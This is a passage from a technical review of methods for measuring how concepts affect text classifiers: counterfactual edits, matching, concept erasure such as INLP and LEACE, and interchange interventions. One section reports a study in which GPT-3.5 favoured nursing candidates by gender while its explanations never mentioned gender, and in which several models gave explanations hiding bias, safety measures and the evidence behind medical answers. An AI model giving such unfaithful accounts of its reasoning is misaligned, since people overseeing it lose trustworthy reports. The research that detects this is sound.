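| Match: predicted concept probabilities (ConVecs) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
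| Match: same predicted labels (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match: general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match: pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |

ConVecs refines Approx by comparing the probabilities that the concept classifier assigns to every possible value, rather than requiring the same labels, so it takes near misses and uncertain labels into account. It hardly improves on Approx for individual texts, but it is better at ranking the concepts by their average effect on a model. Its order-faithfulness for that ranking is 0.82, compared with 0.84 for fine-tuned matching, 0.77 for Approx and 0.62 for generated texts.

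On this benchmark, the generated texts' error distance of 0.55 is no better than that of a method that always predicts no effect. The sensitivities that Toker and colleagues publish allow a rough estimate of that method's error. Averaged over concepts, models and datasets, the absolute changes in the three class probabilities add up to about 0.51. The L2 norm of such an effect is between 61% and 71% of that sum, or roughly 0.33. Always predicting no effect would therefore give an L2 distance and a norm difference of about 0.33 each and a cosine distance of 1, for a combined error of about 0.55.

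Toker and colleagues attribute the failure to the language model's edits, which reflect its rough assumptions about what tends to occur together. The reference texts instead follow the actual causal process. Matched texts come from that same process, so they fit the references better than the edited texts do.

This must be right for some concepts. For example, if Gemini changes the gender in a job application but not the degree, the edited text lacks the change that matters.

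The patients' posts are a better test of whether edits fail because they miss downstream changes. In this dataset, symptoms don't affect one another, except that light sensitivity and a blocked nose can each affect a headache. If the investigator changes dizziness, fever, facial pain, weakness or the headache itself, the correct counterfactual is the same patient with only that symptom changed, which is what a careful editor would write. If missed downstream changes were the problem, edits should do best on this dataset, but their error is highest here, at 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the interviews and 0.52 for the applications.

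For the patients' posts, with Llama 3.1 as the explained model, the generated texts have an order-faithfulness of 0.10, when guessing would give about 0.5. A score that low means most comparisons were either exactly tied or consistently backwards. Small errors by the editor about which symptoms occur together would not cause this, so something else probably went wrong, perhaps in the edits themselves or in how Llama's answers were converted into probabilities.

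Toker and colleagues also compared four prompts on the job applications, using the three explained models they had trained:

| What the prompt specifies | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| The change and a list of all the concepts | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| The change and the confounders to keep fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The change, the confounders and the mediators | 0.57 | 0.54 |

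The paper calls the last prompt the best and uses it everywhere else, but its own scores put that prompt behind two of the others. The best-scoring prompt lists all the concepts and mentions that some may need adjusting, without telling Gemini which causal role each one plays. Its score of 0.54 is still well behind the 0.40 that Approx gets on the same models and data. Causal hints of this kind are clearly not enough for the method to match Approx. However, no prompt included the formulas, so Gemini could not know how much education should change with gender.

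Other differences favour matching. Toker and colleagues average over three matches but describe no averaging for the generated texts. On CEBaB, going from one text to ten lowered the error of Approx by 0.09, so averaging could account for part of its 0.10 lead over generated texts here. Authorship also favours matching, because GPT-4o wrote both the candidate texts and the references, while Gemini wrote the edits.

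On all three benchmarks, the method whose texts most resemble the references scores best. Language models' edits score best on CEBaB, where the references are human edits, and on the tweets, where they are GPT-4's edits. Matches score best on LIBERTy, where the same artificial process produces both the matches and the references. This supports the suspicion that CEBaB inflates the scores of generated texts, but by the same logic LIBERTy inflates those of matches.

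A useful control would measure how much the explained model reacts to rewording alone. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, use a similar control for programs that look for crimes and accidents in CCTV footage. They regenerate the input to six trained detectors with parts of the scene's description removed, then with an equal number of randomly chosen parts removed. Removing the events that lead to an outcome changed all six detectors' scores far more than the random removals did, although both altered the input about as much. The difference disappeared when they left out a training objective that teaches their system to separate such removals, so even this control depends on how they built the generator. For text, the equivalent would be a rewrite that changes the text as much but leaves the concept alone.

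### When a second model picks the text

Fine-tuned matching, which performed best on LIBERTy, is a mixed case. It uses a second trained network to choose the text, but estimates the effect only from the explained model's predictions.

The second network is Microsoft's DeBERTa, which Toker and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the same outcome as the explained models. One of the explained models is also a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict that outcome. They do not state whether the two are the same trained copy, but they are close relatives at the very least. The method works best on this model by a wide margin:

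| Explained model | Fine-tuned matching | Approx | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

The rise from 0.16 for DeBERTa to 0.48 for GPT-4o overstates how much the explained model's relation to the encoder matters, because Approx also does worse on GPT-4o. The last column is a fairer measure. Fine-tuned matching beats Approx by at least twice as much on DeBERTa as on any other model, so much of its success there seems to come from DeBERTa's relation to the encoder. The overall average of 0.34 is therefore too optimistic for explaining a model unrelated to the encoder.

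This result is hard to explain, although it seems to support the 2022 conjecture that a tight connection to the explained model helps. On CEBaB, fine-tuning an encoder to predict the outcome made matching as bad as chance, probably because the nearest neighbour gets the same prediction as the original. That should apply even more strongly when the encoder is nearly the explained model. In the extreme case, the explained model's prediction would always be exactly the same for the match as for the original, so every estimated effect would be zero. By the same calculation as before, such a method would have an error of about 0.6 on DeBERTa, whereas the published figure is 0.16.

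Toker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gives the encoder more meaningful neighbourhoods, but that doesn't explain why a text's nearest neighbours should differ from it in prediction by just the right amount. The number of candidates doesn't explain it either, since the explanation methods had 500 texts to work with, not many fewer than on CEBaB. The obvious things to check in the code are the average size of the estimated effects and whether the search starts from the original text, as the paper describes. Until someone checks these, the results for Approx and ConVecs are a safer guide to what matching can do, because those methods choose texts by concept and not by predicted outcome.

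### The same method on large language models

Large language models also generate explanations of their own outputs. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactual texts to check those explanations.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 had to choose which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each described with a short list of good qualities. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the genders were swapped and nothing else changed, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. That figure should have stayed near 74% if gender had played no part. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 mentioned the candidates' traits or skills about 85% of the time and their age well over half the time, but it never mentioned gender.

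To automate this, Matton and colleagues have a second language model list the concepts in a question, suggest other values and write the edited questions. For each edit, they compare the answers before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ q(y) × ln[ q(y) / p(y) ],

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and q(y) its probability after the edit. For the nurses, D = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. With no change in the answers, it would be 0. The effect of a concept is the average of D over its possible new values.

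The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. The score is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that influence the model. In the nurse example, gender lowers the score because it has a large effect but the explanations never mention it.

Sampling is another source of error with these models, because the investigator sees only sampled answers and has to estimate the probabilities from them. With 100 samples, a share of 74% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points, which hardly matters for a drop of 44 points but would hide a small effect. More samples cost money, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset. They assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size, even if the direction differs from question to question.

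The method was applied to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and all three models gave explanations that hid the influence of their safety measures. On medical questions, the models made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced their answers.

LIBERTy's results count less against this use of generated texts than one might expect, because Matton and colleagues want to know what happens when one concept changes and everything else in the question stays the same, and a minimal edit suits that purpose. Their results still depend on careful editing. If the second model changed a candidate's apparent experience along with the gender, the method would attribute the effects of both changes to gender, and a truthful explanation could look unfaithful.

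## Erasing a concept from the trained model's hidden states

Erasure needs only the original text and a collection of other texts with known concept values, whereas editing and matching both need a second text to compare with the original. The investigator stops the explained model partway through a run, alters its hidden states so that a classifier can no longer predict the concept from them, and lets the run continue. The change in the output is the concept's estimated effect.

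The technique comes from research on fairness. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for uses such as keeping a profession classifier from relying on people's gender. INLP is still popular, although newer methods do less damage to the hidden states.

### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. For a concept with two values, the weights form one vector, w. INLP has three steps:

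1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every state x the part that lies along w: x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w. The product w · x′ is then zero for every text, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered states and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

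The states for which w · x = 0 make up the classifier's *nullspace*, which gives the method its name. If the concept has more than two values, the classifier has one vector per value, and each round removes several directions.

A small dataset in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows how erasure works and what can go wrong. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the service was good and −1 if it was bad. The second is the first plus 1 if the food was good, and the first minus 1 if it was bad. The state is (1, 2) when both were good, (1, 0) for good service with bad food, (−1, 0) for bad service with good food, and (−1, −2) when both were bad.

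Subtracting the first number from the second gives the food value exactly, so the first classifier has w = (−1, 1). For the review with good service and good food, w · x = 1 and w · w = 2, so the new state is (1, 2) − ½(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5). The other three, in the same order as before, become (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5).

The first classifier is now useless, but some information about the food remains. A classifier that predicts good food whenever the numbers are above 1 still gets three of the four reviews right. INLP therefore needs a second round. Only one direction is left, so that round turns all four states into (0, 0). This erases the service along with the food, even though the first number originally recorded only the service.

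Real hidden states have hundreds of numbers, so some information usually survives, but INLP can still damage it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied a case that should be easy, in which some of the numbers record only the concept and predict it perfectly. They proved that INLP's classifier will still put weight on other numbers if those help separate the hardest cases. Projecting along its weights then mixes the concept with unrelated information. When they applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept at all, those classifiers either started using it or became less accurate.

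### Running the remaining layers unchanged

Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last layer after the erasure, as Abraham and colleagues later did on CEBaB. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead left all the weights unchanged, which makes their method a strict in-place intervention. To test BERT on its original task of predicting words, they erased grammatical information from its final hidden states and ran the word-prediction layer on the result. If the model uses the erased information, its accuracy should fall.

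Accuracy could also fall for other reasons, so they added two controls:

- *Random directions.* They removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this did as much harm, the damage from erasure would be no evidence that the model used the property.
- *Restoring the property.* They attached the correct label to each erased state as 32 extra numbers and trained a new output layer. If accuracy stayed low, the erasure must have removed something besides the property.

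The table gives the results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Without erasure, BERT's accuracy was 94%. A *probe* is a classifier trained to read a property from the hidden states.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
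| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows show that a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can read. A probe can identify the start of a phrase far better than by guessing, yet erasing that information does no harm. The probe's accuracy depends only on the hidden states, but the weights of the later layers determine whether the model uses the information. In the two-number example, an output head that reads only the first number does not use the food, even though a probe can recover the food without error.

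This result covers only one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When they hid the word, so that BERT had to predict it from context, erasing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point.

The first row is hard to interpret for a different reason. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions is almost as destructive. The second control also suggests that the removal destroyed other information, since restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 74%, compared with 97% for parts of speech with 12 labels.

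Another problem is that later layers can rebuild a property erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech labels from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still predict them with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Some of the information probably survived in a form that the later layers could use but a linear classifier could not.

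### Mean projection and LEACE

An ideal erasure would remove everything about the concept and nothing else. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed *mean projection*, which replaces INLP's series of classifiers with a single subtraction:

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average state for one value of the concept and μ₋ the average for the other. Removing the direction w makes the two averages equal. In the example, the average state is (0, 1) with good food and (0, −1) with bad food, so mean projection sets the second number to zero and leaves the first alone.

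Mean projection removed gender from a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) with one projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues added random projections after mean projection, they reproduced INLP's other effects on the vectors. INLP's later rounds therefore seem to have much the same effect as random damage. Mean projection's weakness is that a few unusual texts can pull an average far from the typical state.

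Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly what a linear erasure has to achieve. They proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept.
- No number in the state has any covariance with the concept.
- No linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, a class that includes the usual training losses.

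Many transformations meet these conditions. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the states. W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the part linked to the concept. The formula requires no training because everything in it comes from averages and covariances.

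The table shows what each method does to the four reviews.

| Review | Original | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Good service, bad food | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Bad service, good food | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Bad service, bad food | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |

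LEACE keeps the part of the second number that reflects service, which can affect the explanation. Suppose the output head subtracts the first number from the second, so that its output depends only on food. After LEACE, the output is 0 for every review, as it should be. After mean projection, the output is −1 when the service was good and 1 when it was bad, so it now depends on service, which did not affect it before.

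The choice of method can also change the conclusion about where a model uses a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17.

To stop later layers from rebuilding the concept, they also applied LEACE to every layer in turn. They then measured how poorly each model predicted text, in bits per byte. For the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an earlier method that also makes the averages equal, raised it to 3.24. The two methods have the same guarantee, but their estimates of the effect differed by a factor of about 2.5.

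### What remains after the averages are equal

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, which is always 0 for bad food and equally often −1 or 1 for good food. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the number always gives 0 for bad food and 1 for good food. A neural network's non-linear layers can perform this kind of calculation.

Such traces are common in practice. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier identified a word's gender association only 49% of the time, but a small neural network identified it 85% of the time. After mean projection, a non-linear classifier identified it 82% of the time.

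Even linear scores can retain some information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can have the same average for two groups and still rank them usefully. For example, if the score is 1, 1 or −2 for good food and always 0 for bad food, both averages are zero, but good food scores higher two times out of three. Information can also survive within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unreadable across a whole set of biographies but still readable among those of nurses.

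Some erasers are non-linear. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network. But Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information is computationally infeasible, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

### The 2025 rerun of amnesic probing

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. Two of its authors had helped develop mean projection. The study covered grammatical relations and the two sets of part-of-speech labels, and compared each method with removing an equal number of random directions. The table gives BERT's word accuracy when the word was unmasked, which was 94.1% before any erasure.

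| Property erased | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP fails the random control for the first two properties, where removing random directions does more damage than erasing the property. It removed 779 and 765 directions for these properties, many of them overlapping, while the other two methods, mean projection and LEACE, removed 41 and 45. With those two methods, erasing the property always does more harm than random removal. The pattern is the same when BERT predicts a masked word.

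Most of INLP's effect on accuracy seems to have come from removing information other than the target property. INLP lowered accuracy by 85, 80 and 21 points for the three properties, compared with 7, 23 and 4 points for LEACE. If the LEACE figures are the properties' true contributions, then 91%, 71% and 81% of INLP's effect came from losing other information. If the mean projection figures are used instead, the shares are 83%, 64% and 66%.

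These shares are probably too high. All three methods reduced probe accuracy to roughly that of always guessing the most common label, but INLP removed so many directions that it may also have destroyed non-linear traces of the property. If so, some of the extra damage from INLP would be a real effect of losing the property.

The finding that BERT uses these properties still holds under the more precise methods, but the effect sizes change. Erasing grammatical relations did the most harm in 2020, whereas erasing the 45 part-of-speech labels does the most harm with these methods. Elazar and colleagues chose not to rank the properties because INLP removed a different amount for each.

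The random control is also imperfect, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change to the hidden states. After mean projection erased grammatical relations, the states had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to the originals, compared with 0.97 after random removal. Part of the difference in accuracy may therefore reflect only the larger change.

Restoring the labels brought accuracy to about 97% for both newer methods on all three properties, and to 87%, 92% and 97% for INLP. This supports the view that INLP had destroyed more unrelated information, but the control tends to understate such damage. The labels themselves help to predict words, which is how accuracy can exceed the original 94%, and the newly trained layer may learn to work around the missing information.

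### Concepts that occur together

In the four-review example, good food was equally common with good and bad service. Real concepts are often correlated, which creates a problem for LEACE that better estimation cannot solve.

Suppose the hidden state of the service-only classifier has two numbers, S for service and F for food, each 1 or −1, and the classifier computes 3 + 2S stars. Food and service again agree in nine reviews out of ten, so the covariance between S and F is 0.8. Erasing food with the LEACE formula turns the state (S, F) into (S − 0.8F, 0).

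After the erasure, a review that praises both food and service has a service number of 0.2, so its predicted rating falls from 5 stars to 3.4, even though food has no effect on this classifier. A review that praises the service but criticizes the food gets 6.6 stars, which is above the top of the scale.

On average, LEACE lowers the prediction by 1.6 stars for good food and raises it by 1.6 for bad food. The difference of 3.2 stars equals the one from the naive comparison of averages for this classifier. Because LEACE is guaranteed to make the average state the same for good and bad food, a linear output head must then give both groups the same average prediction, whatever caused the original difference. For such a head, erasure therefore reproduces the correlation that an intervention is supposed to avoid.

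### LEACE on the patients' posts

LIBERTy provides the most direct test of LEACE as a way to estimate concept effects. Toker and colleagues applied LEACE to the three models they had trained to predict a disease from a patient's post. Its error distance was 0.65 and its order-faithfulness was 0.46. Fine-tuned matching did better on the same dataset, scoring 0.36 and 0.75. Those scores also cover two models that were not trained on the task and were harder to explain, so the gap on the three trained models is probably larger.

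An order-faithfulness of 0.46 is no better than guessing, which would score about 0.5. Always predicting no effect would also give a smaller error distance, about 0.53 on these three models, judging by the published sensitivities for headache and weakness.

The error varied widely between models. It was 0.62 for DeBERTa and 0.87 for Qwen 2.5, and the average implies about 0.46 for T5, the only model for which LEACE seems to beat predicting no effect. LEACE was somewhat better at identifying which symptoms matter overall. For DeBERTa, it found two of the three most important ones.

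Correlation between symptoms probably explains much of the failure. In this dataset, the disease causes the symptoms, so symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together. Erasing the headache therefore also removes some of the information in the other symptoms about the disease, and the prediction can change far more than it would if the patient had reported everything except the headache.

### Only one question to ask

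An erasure method can at most estimate what would happen if a concept were absent. Toker and colleagues therefore used LEACE only on the patients' posts, because a symptom can be absent. A nurse's department or an applicant's gender changes from one value to another, and an erasure method cannot take the new value into account. For a review that praises the food, it gives the same estimate whether the investigator wants to know what would happen if the review criticized the food or if it didn't mention the food.

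Even for a symptom, LEACE does not quite simulate absence, because it moves each group's average state to the average of all the texts. If 40% of patients have a headache, their average state moves only 60% of the way to that of patients without one. The result is closer to a post that doesn't say whether the patient has a headache than to one from a patient who doesn't have one. The nearest equivalent in CEBaB is a change to "unknown".

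## Changing a concept's value inside the trained model

To find out what the classifier would have predicted if the lobster had been terrible, an investigator has to make the hidden states represent the food as bad. Erasing the information that it was good is not enough. Some methods copy the new value from a run on another text, while others calculate what the hidden state would have been if the food had been bad.

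### Copying from another run

In an *interchange intervention*, the investigator runs the explained model on a source text and saves part of a hidden state. They then run the model on the base text, whose prediction needs explaining, and replace the same part of the hidden state with the saved values before the run continues. The weights don't change, so this is a strict in-place intervention.

It is difficult to choose what to copy. Copying a whole layer would replace everything about the base review, so the model would give its prediction for the source review. Copying a few neurons works only if those neurons encode the food concept and nothing else.

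Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a toy network for which copying neurons fails. It has two inputs, which we can read as food and service, each 1 if good and 0 if bad. It should answer yes only if both are good. Its two neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94 × food − 0.34 × service

h₂ = 0.34 × food + 0.94 × service,

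and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Suppose the base has bad food and good service, so its state is (−0.34, 0.94), and the source has both good, with the state (0.60, 1.28). Making the food good should change the answer to yes. But copying h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and copying h₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, so the answer stays no either way.

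The two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the investigator reverses the rotation, the first coordinate is the food input and the second is the service input. Copying the first coordinate and then reapplying the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs yes.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation. The edited state is

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source],

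where R is the rotation, I leaves a state unchanged and D selects the coordinates to copy. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the output after each swap matches what the investigator's hypothesis predicts. The investigator has to choose how many coordinates to copy, although a later version, Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too. The share of new swaps that produce the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

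Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks. In one, a small network received four items and had to say whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. In the other, a language model judged whether a sentence implied another that differed by one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The part of the state that seemed to hold the relation between the two words turned out to hold the words themselves. A perfect score is therefore compatible with more than one account of what a state represents.

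DAS also requires the right output for every training swap. In these tasks that output follows from logic, but for the lobster review it is the effect the investigator wants to estimate. An investigator who has edited reviews could use the model's outputs on them instead. DAS is therefore better suited to testing a hypothesis about the computation than to predicting unknown concept effects.

### Calculating the new state

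Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, do without a source text. They combine linear erasure with regression:

1. Split each hidden state x into x∥, the part along the directions that covary with the concept, and x⊥, the rest.
2. Among training texts in which the concept has the new value z, fit a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥.
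3. Keep the original text's x⊥ and replace its x∥ with the prediction, W(z)x⊥ + b(z).

In the four-review example from the section on erasure, the first number in each state records the service, and the second combines service and food. Only the second covaries with food, so it is x∥ and the first is x⊥. In reviews with bad food, the second number always equals the first minus 1. The method therefore changes the state for good service and good food, (1, 2), to (1, 0), which is the state for good service and bad food.

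The method fails when concepts are correlated, for much the same reason as LEACE. For example, the service-only classifier has hidden state (S, F) and predicts a rating of 3 + 2S stars, and food and service agree in nine reviews out of ten. For a review that praises both, changing the food to bad should turn (1, 1) into (1, −1). The method gives (−0.6, −1) instead, because x∥ includes some of the service, and the regression sets that part to the service that usually accompanies bad food. The predicted rating falls from 5 stars to 1.8, and this drop of 3.2 is again the naive difference between the averages.

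Lemberger and Saillenfest's tests on artificial data support the same conclusion. They generated short texts about people in one of five moods, with first names that indicate gender. When gender and mood were unrelated, the calculated state and the state of the properly edited text led to the same predicted mood in 83% of cases. When 80% of the joyful texts but 20% of the others were about women, agreement fell to 72%, and the method estimated the average effect of gender at 0.28, when the true value was 0.23.

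### The results on CEBaB

For CEBaB, Lemberger and Saillenfest fine-tuned BERT to predict star ratings, froze it, and trained a logistic regression classifier on its final hidden state. They explain this classifier, which takes the calculated state directly as input, so the results do not show how well the method would work at earlier layers.

The table gives average effects in stars. The true effects come from the human edits, and Approx is the method that substitutes another diner's review.

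| Concept | Negative to positive: true | Calculated state | Approx | Negative to unknown: true | Calculated state | Approx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Lemberger and Saillenfest describe their estimates as well aligned with the true effects. This is fair for changes to "unknown" from either positive or negative, where the average error is 0.15 stars, compared with 0.22 for Approx. But for changes from negative to positive, which erasure cannot estimate at all, the average error is 0.42 stars, compared with 0.08 for Approx. Their method overstates three of these four effects, probably because diners who like one thing about a restaurant tend to like the others.

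For individual reviews, the calculated states had an L2 error of 0.71 and a norm difference of 0.41, compared with 0.81 and 0.49 for Approx. Their cosine distance was 0.87, slightly worse than Approx's 0.83 and not much better than the 1.00 for random guesses. So the method gets the size of an effect roughly right but gives little information about how that effect is spread over the five ratings. Approx also did worse here than in the original CEBaB experiments, where its cosine distance for BERT was 0.61, perhaps because the classifier that supplied its concept labels was right only 68% of the time.

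The method is most useful when the counterfactual text is hard to write. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied it to a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies. Of the male interior designers whom the classifier labelled correctly once their gender was set to female, 38% had originally been labelled architects. Earlier researchers had found ten such pairs of occupations by swapping gendered words in the biographies, and the calculated states recovered eight.

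### Did the edit do what it was meant to do?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, test the edited state itself before looking at the model's output. They train separate *validation probes* to read concepts from hidden states, using texts that played no part in constructing the edit, and define three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Completeness* is how closely the probe's reading of the target concept matches the intended one. After a change to plural, the probe should give plural a probability of 1. After a removal, it should give every value the same probability.
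- *Selectivity* is how little the probe's reading of other concepts changes.
- *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low.

The scores use the total variation distance δ, half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Completeness is 1 − δ for a change of value and 1 − δk/(k − 1) for a removal, where k is the number of possible values. For example, if the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9 after a change to plural, completeness is 0.9. If the probe still gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after a removal, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4.

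The model being explained was BERT, which had to fill in a missing verb in sentences from Wikipedia, such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, which determines whether the verb should be "locks" or "lock". The concept to leave unchanged was whether the noun just before the verb ("keys") is singular or plural. The table shows the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

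| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear change of value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear change of value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear change of value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear change of value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

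The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because they use the same classifiers. INLP moves the state onto each classifier's boundary between singular and plural, while AlterRep moves it past the boundary to the other side. The three non-linear methods adjust the state until a small neural network predicts the new value from it.

With every method, stronger edits are generally more complete but less selective. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

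The large gap between changing and removing a value comes partly from the test. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 0.83. The probe was trained only on singular and plural subjects, so nothing in its training taught it to output 50:50 for a state that was neither. Canby and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number.

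The test is also lenient towards changes of value. A state pushed far past the boundary gets the maximum completeness score, however strange it is in other respects, and selectivity covers only one other concept. AlterRep has a strong effect on BERT, which chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before the edit and, in most settings, almost never after it. But neither the test scores nor this effect can show whether the edited states resemble any that BERT produces by itself.

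### States the network never produces

The main objection to all in-place interventions is that an edit may create a kind of state that real texts don't produce. Training didn't shape the later layers to handle such states, so the model's response may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that an edit can easily move a model's internal state outside the region of natural states, even when every copied value comes from a real text. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a circle of radius r around a central point. Copying the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) into a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. They prove that repeated swaps will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned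 with the coordinate axes. They also found measurable differences between edited and natural states for three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

Some edits are much larger. *Steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports steering vectors with lengths of 211 and 20 in two models whose hidden states naturally changed by median lengths of only 2.7 and 0.8. Steering with vectors scaled to these natural lengths had almost no effect. In one model, a vector made for a different task worked slightly better than the intended vector when scaled to the same length as it.

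An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual part has no effect on later layers. The danger is that the edit activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on real texts. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that predicts class A when the sum of three units is above zero. For real inputs from class A, only the first or second unit is active, and for class B none is. They add the average difference between the classes to two class B states. Both predictions change to A, but one changes because of the third unit, which is never active for real inputs. Someone who saw only the outputs would count both edits as successes.

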